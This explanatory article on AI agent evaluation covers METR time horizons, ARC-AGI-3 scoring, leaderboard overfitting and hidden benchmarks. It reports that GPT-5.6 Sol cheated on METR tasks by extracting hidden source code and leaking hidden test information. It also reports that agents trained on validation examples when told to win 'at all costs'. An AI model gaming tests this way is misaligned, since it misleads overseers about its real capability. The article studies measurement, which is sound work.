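The evaluator supplies a list of attempts, each with a pass or fail and the expert time for its task. Logistic regression then finds the h and β that make those results most probable. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. They grouped similar tasks into families and divided each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so nine closely related tasks count as much as three unrelated ones.

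The calculation treats expert times as exact. Only the ratio of h to t matters, so if every expert time is 25% too long, the horizon is 25% too long as well. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly redrawing families, tasks and attempts at random, so the intervals cannot reflect an error that all the times share.

The horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person. It is not how long the agent can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. An agent with a four-hour horizon might finish in ten minutes a task that takes a person four hours, or work on it all night and fail.

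### A fourfold difference

Suppose an agent attempts public tasks that take experts 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 hours, and hidden tasks of the same four lengths. All the numbers in this example are invented. The slope is β = 1 in both sets, but the agent's horizon is 4 hours on the public tasks and 1 hour on the hidden ones. The curve gives these success rates:

| Expert time | Public tasks (h = 4 hours) | Hidden tasks (h = 1 hour) |
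| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 hours | 95.3% | 73.1% |
| 1 hour | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 hours | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 4 hours | 50.0% | 11.9% |
| Mean pass rate | 76.6% | 40.5% |

The agent's pass rate is 36 points higher on public tasks than on hidden ones, and its time horizon is four times as long. It does as well on public tasks that take an expert two hours as on hidden tasks that take an expert half an hour.

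Many users need an agent that succeeds more than half the time. At an 80% success rate, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h / 2^(ln 4 / β), or h / 2.61 when β = 1. For this agent it is about 1.5 hours on the public tasks and 23 minutes on the hidden ones. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is larger for real agents. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.5 to 0.7.

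The size of a gap in percentage points depends on which tasks the evaluator used. If the tasks took 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours instead, the same two horizons would give pass rates of 11.3% and 1.9%, a gap of 9 points. With the original tasks and a β of 0.6, the gap would be 26 points. The horizons differ by a factor of four in all three cases.

Expert times can also show that a gap is harmless. Suppose the agent's horizon is 4 hours on both sets, but the hidden tasks take experts 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. The agent passes 76.6% of the public tasks and 40.5% of the hidden ones. These pass rates are the same as before, so they can't distinguish the two cases on their own, but this time the whole gap comes from the hidden tasks being longer.

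This method works only to the extent that expert time reflects difficulty. Kwa and colleagues warn that tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for models, so a set that happens to contain easier tasks raises every model's time horizon. This error largely cancels in a comparison of two agents on the same tasks, but not in a comparison of one agent's horizons on a public set and a hidden set.

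### Three horizons for one model

A horizon also depends on what the evaluator counts as a pass. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its usual harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

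| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper bound of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Counting the cheating attempts as successes would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon more than twentyfold.

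A simplified example shows how one rule can matter so much. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its attempts at 2-hour tasks. At 16-hour tasks, it passes 40% honestly, passes another 30% by cheating and fails the remaining 30%. These numbers are invented too, but with only two lengths, the curve fits them exactly:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Pass rate at 2 hours | Pass rate at 16 hours | β | 50% horizon |
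| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 80% | 40% | 0.60 | 10 hours |
| Discard | 80% | 57% | 0.37 | 28 hours |
| Count as successes | 80% | 70% | 0.18 | 420 hours |

In the last row, the pass rate falls by 10 points between 2 and 16 hours. If the curve continues at that rate, it reaches 50% at 420 hours, although no task was longer than 16 hours. A 30-point change in the pass rate on the long tasks has therefore multiplied the horizon by 42. The effect is largest when the agent does well on the longest tasks in the set, because there are no results from harder tasks to lower the curve.

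Each rule makes an assumption about what the agent would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure assumes it would never have solved the task, which probably underestimates a capable model, while counting it as success assumes it always would have. Discarding the attempts assumes it would have succeeded as often as in the remaining ones, and for GPT-5.6 Sol this left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The true figure could be lower than even 11.3 hours, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success under all three rules. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the attempts would give better evidence than any of the three.

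METR doesn't consider any of its estimates robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but based this judgment on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It also believes the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator with the same tasks might have found a different rate of cheating.

### Counting actions instead of hours

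*ARC-AGI-3* compares agents with people by counting actions, including those used to discover the rules. Only commands sent to the game count, so reasoning between moves does not lower a model's score, however long it takes.

Ten members of the public try each game once. For every level, the ARC Prize Foundation ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they used and takes the median person's count as the baseline. If two people are in the middle, it uses the one who took more actions, so with either four or five finishers the baseline is the third-best result. The foundation calls this the "upper-median best" human. Like METR's times, the baseline leaves out everyone who failed. A game qualifies if two of the ten people finish it, so the baseline for a late level may come from a small group of the best players.

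With b as the human baseline and a as the agent's number of actions, the score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, b/a)²

An uncompleted level scores 0. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks half marks would be too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions. The 1.15 limits the reward for finding an exploit that skips most of a level. The printed formula allows up to 1.15², or 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.

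Later levels are harder and count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the score is

E = min( Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l , Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l·Sₗ / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l )

The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the early ones. The benchmark score is the average of E over all games. Here is an invented game with five levels, the number the paper uses for its formula, although it says elsewhere that every game has at least six:

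| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15² = 1.3225 | 1.3225 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weighted average is 4.8225/15, or 32%. This is below the limit of 6/15, or 40%, for an agent that completes three levels, so the agent's score for the game is 32%. The unweighted share of levels completed is 60%.

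To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions on a level as a person takes. The paper's example is an agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10. The formula gives this agent 1%, but in an official run the foundation would stop it at 50 actions and score it 0.

An ARC-AGI-3 score is not a pass rate, because it depends on how many actions an agent takes as well as which levels it completes. A score of 63% could come from an agent that completes every level with about 26% more actions than people, or from one that matches people on 63% of the games and completes nothing in the rest. The score is also hard to express as a time horizon, since a model could use few actions and still be slow and expensive.

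### Two harnesses, two scores

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the same 55 semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference is in how the harness handles the model's memory. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results from both kinds. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for each setting of how much the model reasons:

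| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

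The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The adapter matters more than reasoning effort, since Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

Adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster overall and used 49% fewer tokens on the cases both harnesses solved. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one finished.

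With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. People playing the games can remember their earlier moves and thoughts, so the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models because it gives each the same interface. ARC Prize now reports both.

Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. Many outlets set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the second figure came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the comparison and admits that the site had made it too. In the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

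OpenAI had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol with preserved reasoning and condensed conversations in July, and got 38.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) refers to a threefold rise, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so OpenAI was probably using a different starting score. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told The Decoder that differing settings might make comparisons between companies less fair, but he accepts them if the companies clearly report the settings and the cost.

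Astra played the same hidden games both times, so hiding them could not have prevented any of this confusion. A score on a hidden test needs a description of the harness as much as a score on a public test does.

### A combined report

A report that gives all these measures side by side lets readers check the most likely explanations for a gap. The following table is a synthesis of practices from several evaluations, not an established standard. It continues the invented example of the agent with public and hidden horizons of 4 hours and 1 hour:

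| Measure | Public set | Hidden set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks, and attempts at each | 100 tasks, 8 attempts | 100 tasks, 8 attempts |
| Expert times | 25 tasks each of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 hours | The same |
| Tasks with measured rather than estimated times | 90 | 85 |
| Expert attempts that succeeded | 78% | 74% |
| Pass rate, with 95% interval | 76.6% (68 to 85%) | 40.5% (31 to 50%) |
| Validator errors found by experts | 1 of 50 passes, 2 of 50 failures | 2 of 50 passes, 3 of 50 failures |
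| Pass rate corrected for these errors | 76% | 42% |
| 50% horizon, with 95% interval | 4 hours (2.8 to 5.7) | 1 hour (0.7 to 1.4) |
| 80% horizon | 1.5 hours | 23 minutes |
| Attempts flagged as cheating and counted as failures | 3% | 1% |
| 50% horizon if these counted as successes | 4.6 hours | 1.0 hours |
| Tasks passed on all 8 attempts | 28% | 2% |
| Cost per attempt | $6 | $9 |
| Cost per success | $7.83 | $22.22 |
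| Median elapsed time per attempt | 35 minutes | 50 minutes |

The report should also name the model version, harness and effort setting, and both columns should use the same ones.

In this example, both sets have the same mix of task lengths, so longer hidden tasks don't explain the gap. Validator errors explain about 2 of the 36 points. The treatment of cheating hardly matters here, unlike for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent may be familiar with the public tasks, or the hidden tasks may be harder in a way that expert time doesn't capture. The table can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing a second agent that has never seen the public tasks could help.

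Reliability differs much more than the pass rates do. If attempts at the same task are independent, the curve implies that the agent would pass 28% of the public tasks on all eight attempts, but only 2% of the hidden ones. A company that wants to leave the agent unsupervised would care more about these figures than about the 50% horizon. Counting the money spent on failed attempts, each success on the hidden tasks costs nearly three times as much as one on the public tasks.

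Each task counts once in the intervals, however many times the agent attempted it. The intervals are too narrow because their calculation treats the tasks as unrelated, the expert times as exact and the slope as known.

### What one number leaves out

Critics can object that human time is only one kind of difficulty. In an extreme case, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 11 hours on METR's software tasks but scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games when the benchmark came out. People who finished one of the candidate games took a median of 8.1 minutes. Some of the contrast comes from the harness, which gave models little help with memory, but the software horizon was still a very poor predictor of performance on these short games.

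Even within software work, the time a task takes a human only partly predicts how well models will do on it. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. Success rates also drop suddenly between tasks of under a minute and the next set of tasks, rather than declining gradually as a single smooth curve would predict.

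One alternative is to estimate difficulty from the agents' results. Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, rates a question as hard if few people answer it correctly. This could capture whatever makes a task hard for agents. Models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between pairs. But the ratings would depend on which agents the evaluator had tested, and a task would look easy if they had all memorised its solution. Expert times don't depend on the agents, so contamination can't change them. That makes them more useful for comparing public and hidden sets, even if they predict agents' results less well.

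METR also defends its measure more as a guide to trends than to single values. Models improved at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks, and a poor sample of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in how fast horizons are growing than in any one model's horizon. This is a good defence for tracking progress, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular agent can do a particular job.

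Another objection is that a single horizon hides uneven skills. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 8 hours on data processing and 30 minutes on computer security, with β = 1 for both. If an evaluator mixes the two kinds of task equally at every length, the agent's overall horizon is about 2 hours, because it succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks. But its chance of success on a two-hour task is 88% for data processing and 12% for security.

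A low slope can be a sign of uneven skills. The agent's overall 80% horizon is about 22 minutes, and its 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long. For each skill separately, the ratio is 2.6. The ratios of four to six in METR's data could therefore partly reflect uneven skills, though they could also come from differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length.

The obvious remedy is to report a separate horizon for each skill, but this needs many more tasks. In the combined report, 100 public tasks gave an interval of 2.8 to 5.7 hours around the 4-hour horizon. If those tasks were split equally among four skills, each skill would have 25, and the interval around a 4-hour horizon would widen to about 2 to 8 hours.

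## What repeated scoring does to a held-out set

The confidence interval around an agent's score assumes that the evaluator tested one agent once, but developers usually test many versions and keep the one that scores best. They learn a little about the hidden tasks from each score, so by keeping the changes that raise the score, they can fit an agent to tasks they have never seen.

### The best of twenty equal agents

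Suppose a developer builds 20 agents, and each would pass 50% of all tasks of the relevant kind. The evaluator runs every agent on the same 100 independent tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. If the agents' results are also independent of each other, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate:

expected best score = 50% + 1.87 × 5 points ≈ 59%

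One such agent has only about a 4% chance of scoring 59% or more, but the best of 20 has about a 60% chance.

On 100 new tasks, the winner should score about 50% again, give or take the usual 5 points. It came first because the original tasks happened to suit it or its attempts happened to go well, and neither kind of luck carries over to new tasks.

The expected best score depends on how many equal agents the developer tries and how many tasks there are:

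| Agents tried | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 51.8% | 50.6% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% | 51.3% |

Real agents differ in ability, so choosing the best one is still worthwhile. If the 20 true pass rates also had a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner would score about 63% on average and have a true rate of about 57%. Versions of one agent also tend to pass and fail the same tasks, which reduces the inflation. If their scores had a correlation of 0.75, the 9-point inflation in the first example would fall to about 5.

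### Building on earlier scores

When a developer chooses the 20 agents in advance, the evaluator can correct for picking the best score. If every agent's true success rate were 50%, the best of the 20 would reach 65% less than 5% of the time, so a winner with that score is probably better than 50%. But developers usually decide what to try next after seeing the last score, and this simple correction then no longer works. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues call this practice adaptive reuse in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015).

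Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how much worse adaptive reuse can be. Suppose 100 hidden questions have yes-or-no answers:

1. The developer submits 100 agents that guess. Each works out its guess from the text of the question, so it always gives the same answer to the same question.
2. The developer keeps the agents that score 50% or more, which is about half of them. On these questions, the average kept agent is right about 54% of the time.
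3. The developer submits a new agent that takes a majority vote of the kept agents.

The vote combines many slight advantages and scores about 71%, compared with about 62.5% for the best single guesser. On new questions, the vote is right half the time, like any other guess.

With k submissions and n test items, this attack inflates the score in proportion to √(k/n). For agents chosen in advance, the inflation grows far more slowly, in proportion to √(log k / n).

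A developer can overfit even a large held-out set by querying it enough times. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out ones. Every record had 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no model could reliably beat 50% accuracy on new data. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, which amounted to making thousands of small queries to the held-out set. A model combining 500 of these variables scored over 63% on both sets.

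### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the developer and the held-out set. The developer also has a training set, for which public tasks could serve in an agent evaluation. For each agent, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It calculates the agent's score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold T, plus some random noise, it reports the training score.
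3. Otherwise, it reports the held-out score with some noise added and deducts one from a budget B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points and ignoring the noise, the developer of an agent that scores 70% on public tasks and 68% on hidden ones would see "70%". This tells the developer only that the two scores are close, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden tasks. If the hidden score were 58%, the developer might see "57%" because of the noise, and the budget would fall by one. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a data set without revealing much about any one record.

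The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value until the developer has overfitted the training set B times. For m queries, the number of held-out items needed is of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{ B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ)) }

The number of queries appears only inside logarithms, so a large enough set can answer a very large number of them. However, the formula leaves out large constants. When the proof's constants are included, answering 100 queries with a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one would require about 1.4 million items. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those settings for direct use. Their simulation used much looser ones with the 10,000 held-out records, and the reported accuracy was off by no more than about 4 points.

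Agent evaluations may break several of Thresholdout's assumptions. The held-out items have to be independent draws from one distribution, but agent tasks often come in groups from the same codebase or website. The training set has to be a reasonable guide to the held-out set, or nearly every query will use up some of the budget. That would happen with ARC-AGI-3, whose private games are deliberately harder than its public ones. Thresholdout also has to be the developer's only source of information about the held-out set, which isn't the case if the model has seen the hidden tasks in training or the developer can read the logs.

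### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm is simpler and needs no training set. It keeps a record of the best score so far and a step size η. If a new score beats the record by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, it shows the old record again. With a step of 5 points, a developer who submits five agents might see this:

| Submission | Actual score | Score shown |
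| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 53% | 50% |
| 3 | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 58% | 60% |
| 5 | 63% | 60% |

The developer cannot tell that the second agent did better than the third, so they cannot combine small advantages. The record can rise at most about 1/η times, which also limits how much the developer can learn from the whole sequence of answers.

The Ladder guarantees the accuracy of only the best score so far. However the developer chooses the k submissions, the error in that score is, with high probability, at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where n is the number of held-out examples. Because the Ladder does not guarantee an accurate score for every submission, it is not subject to the result that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive queries. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee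 an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n).

For small sets, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. With 20 submissions and 95% confidence, the theorem allows an error of about 14 points on a set of 10,000 items and almost 70 points on a set of 100, even with the best step size.

Choosing a step in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step automatically. It requires a new submission to beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between them. Under the voting attack, on a leaderboard scored on 4,000 items, this version showed only a small bias, while the bias of ordinary scores grew quickly. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the rankings hardly changed. The contest had little overfitting to begin with, so this result shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not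 that it helps.

This version would not solve the problem of the 20 equal agents either. On 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two agents' scores is about 7 points. If the first agent scores 50%, there is about a 73% chance that at least one of the other 19 scores 58% or more, and the Ladder would publish that score. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a weakness that causes severe leaderboard overfitting on small samples.

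Like Thresholdout, the Ladder assumes that test items are independent and that nothing leaks by another route. If it keeps a record for each team, it also assumes that each team has only one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

### New tests for old benchmarks

These results show what a determined developer could do, but the evidence from ordinary research is much more reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been tuning models on for almost ten years. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and 10,000 for ImageNet (1,000 classes), using the original image sources and labelling instructions.

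Every model scored lower on the new tests, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet:

| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | cudaconvnet, an older network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an older network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

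Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts: adaptation to the old test set, a difference between the kinds of images in the two sets, and sampling error. Sampling error is only about 1 point either way. Newer models lost fewer points than older ones, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If adaptation explained most of the rest of the drop, newer models should have lost more, because they came after more years of tuning on the same images.

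A difference in the images is the more likely cause. Recht and colleagues made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photos. The sets differed in how readily labellers had matched each photo to its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original test on one set and 2.1 points above it on another, although the labels in both were correct.

The smaller drops for newer models are weaker evidence against adaptation than they appear. A harder test usually lowers a model's score by fewer points if the score was already close to 100%. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older network's doubled. Recht and colleagues describe a statistical model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, both on a bell-curve scale. On that scale, the two CIFAR-10 networks in the table dropped by almost exactly the same amount.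 So newer models don't seem to have adapted much more than older ones, but they may have adapted as much. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out adaptation causing the same drop in every model, and that testing for this would require new images from exactly the same distribution.

Kaggle's contests come close to providing this, because Kaggle randomly splits each test set into one part for the public leaderboard and another for the private one. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) analysed 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, and looked most closely at 34 that used accuracy as the score. In all but one, public and private accuracy rose together and stayed close. The organisers of the exception confirmed that their split had not been properly random.

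The top 10% of submissions, which are probably the most adapted to the public part, showed more signs of overfitting. In the four largest accuracy contests, the gaps between their public and private scores were mostly bigger than chance would produce, but no more than about 1 point. Two other contests had substantial gaps among the top submissions. One had a public test set of 90 items. The other had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat both contests as outliers, but they are probably the most relevant in the study to agent evaluations, since many agent benchmarks have about 100 tasks or draw several hundred from a dozen codebases.

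Automated searches can also overfit without anyone trying to cheat. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed searches in which a program tries many settings for a model and keeps the one that scores best on validation data. In their paper, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, about 40% of the searches showed some overfitting to that score.

### Research agents that see only scores

An AI agent can try hundreds of ideas without tiring, so it might overfit more than people do. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested this on eight machine learning problems, including image recognition and language modelling. An agent built on Claude Opus repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set that the agent could not open. The researchers kept a third set untouched to check the results.

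The agent ran for up to several hundred rounds on each of eight problems, and on all eight its validation scores stayed close to its scores on the untouched set. Bertran and colleagues suspected that this was because good strategies are short. An agent may see hundreds of scores but end up with a strategy that another expert could follow from one line of notes, which leaves little room for the quirks of a particular test set.

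To check, they had a second agent summarize the first agent's strategy in a note of at most 32 tokens. A third agent then had to build a model from only this note and the training data. They did this at 41 points where the first agent had reached a new best score. In 38 of the 41, the rebuilt model's validation score was within 5% of the original's, or better. Without a note, the third agent did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the notes did contain useful information.

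The researchers also replaced the scores with a single bit that told the agent whether it had beaten its own record. It did at least as well on the untouched set for all eight problems. A limit on the length of the feedback also gives a guarantee. For the model that sets the j-th record within T attempts, the error is at most

ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ), where N is the number of ways to choose j − 1 items from T − 1

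Here δ is the allowed chance of failure for that record. With 50 attempts, up to seven records, 5,000 items and 95% confidence overall, the seventh record is accurate to within 4.7 points. The actual gaps on the five classification problems were 0 to 1.9 points. With 100 items instead of 5,000, the formula gives a margin of 33 points.

The agents overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on the untouched set. The agents had trained on the validation examples, much as other agents did when evaluators left labels in the workspace. Separate agents then tried to reproduce each result from only a note of up to 128 tokens. Their failures flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

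Bertran and colleagues found no overfitting through scores alone, but their validation sets had at least 5,000 items whenever the agent saw only scores. Some sets in the overfitting experiment had as few as 200 items, and some had deliberately wrong labels, but the agents there could also read the examples. The study did not test score-only access to a set of 100 or 200 tasks, which is the combination most like a typical agent benchmark.

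On a set of only 100 tasks, a short description of the winning agent offers little protection against an inflated score. Identifying the winner among 20 equally capable agents takes fewer than 5 bits, but its score is 9 points too high.

### Protecting a small set

Evaluators have four main ways to limit the damage:

| Measure | What it protects against | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited submissions | Long sequences of trial and error | Developers get less help, and extra accounts can get around the limit |
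| Coarse feedback | Collecting and combining small advantages | Small real improvements are invisible |
| A final untouched set | All inflation from earlier scores | Fewer tasks for everything else, and only one clean use |
| Replacing used tasks | Inflation that builds up over time | New tasks, new expert times and less comparable scores |

Limiting submissions helps only modestly unless the limit is strict. With 100 tasks, cutting the number of equally capable agents from 100 to 20 lowers the expected best score only from 62.5% to 59.3%. A limit of five lowers it to 55.8%, but few developers could work with so little feedback.

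Rounding scores protects a held-out set only if the rounding is very coarse. Blum and Hardt show that their voting attack works whenever scores are rounded more finely than about 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks. For 100 tasks, that is 10 percentage points. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places in 2015. Rounding to the nearest whole percentage point on a 100-task set hides nothing, because every score is already a whole number. Telling developers only whether they beat their record is better, and in Bertran and colleagues' experiment it didn't hurt the agent's performance, but an agent can still win by luck.

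A final untouched set removes the bias whatever the developer did earlier, provided that no tasks have leaked. An evaluator with 200 tasks could use 100 for development scores and keep 100 for the end. The final score would have a standard error of 5 points, compared with 3.5 if all 200 were used. The developer has to choose one agent before the final test, because if the evaluator tests all 20 and reports the best result, the expected score is 59% again. For a benchmark of this size, a final set is probably the best of the four options, because it is the only one that gives an unbiased score without a constant supply of new tasks. The set is no longer untouched once the developer uses the result to improve the next version.

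According to Dwork and colleagues, the only known safe approach before Thresholdout was to collect fresh data whenever a decision depended on earlier results. That is easy for a benchmark with a task generator, which needs only a new private seed, but takes much more work when people must write the tasks and experts must be timed on them. Replacing some of the tasks removes only part of the inflation. If the evaluator swaps half of the 100 tasks after choosing the best of the 20 agents, the winner should still score about 59% on the old half and 50% on the new half, or nearly 55% overall. Reporting the two halves separately would show the difference, but with 50 tasks in each, a 9-point gap could easily be due to chance.

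## Secrecy, reproducibility and trust

A final untouched set only helps readers who trust the evaluator to leave it untouched. Suppose an evaluator announces that an agent completed 72% of 300 hidden tasks. Outsiders can't rerun the test, look for broken tasks or check that every agent had the same time limit, so they can't tell whether the score is wrong. Secrecy prevents the kind of outside review that exposed the faults in τ-bench and SWE-Bench Pro.

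The owner of a hidden test may also have reasons to favour one developer. Without falsifying anything, it could let one company see some tasks early or make more attempts than its rivals. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe a case from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest. Readers could not see the other 26 results, so they could not tell how much of the published version's score was luck.

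### Private content, public design

Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators hide a benchmark's content, including the questions and answers, but publish its design. The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures that ability. The proposal follows the example of the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

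Some results from economics support hiding a test's content. In one model, an employer tells a worker that one of two formulas will decide their pay, but not which one, so the worker has to put effort into everything that either formula rewards. This can work better than any fully open scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about their own strengths. Other models favour openness when people respond to known criteria by actually improving. Together, these results support publishing a test's design while hiding its content. A developer who knows that a test covers Python repairs can make an agent better at Python repairs, while one who has the list of bugs can fit the agent to those particular bugs instead.

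The proposal is less clear about the scoring rule, which the paper sometimes treats as content to hide and sometimes as design to publish. For agents, evaluators should publish the substance of the rule, because otherwise good repairs can fail, as they did in the Pylint task. An evaluator can announce that a repaired function must give the right answer for every valid formula without revealing which formulas it will test.

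The best example of the approach in computing is NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test. NIST runs companies' algorithms on photos that the companies never see, and often keeps the photos secret even after the test is over. It publishes its protocols, how often each algorithm matches photos of different people or fails to match photos of the same person, and studies of problems such as demographic bias. Truong and colleagues call this the gold standard, but rate its design as only moderately open because outsiders see little of the specific tasks.

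Agent evaluators would find NIST's face recognition test hard to copy. Whether two photos show the same person is a simple question with a definite answer, so a short protocol describes the test almost completely. Developers also send their software to NIST, whereas testing most leading language models requires sending the test to the developer's servers. And NIST is a government institute that sells nothing to the companies it ranks.

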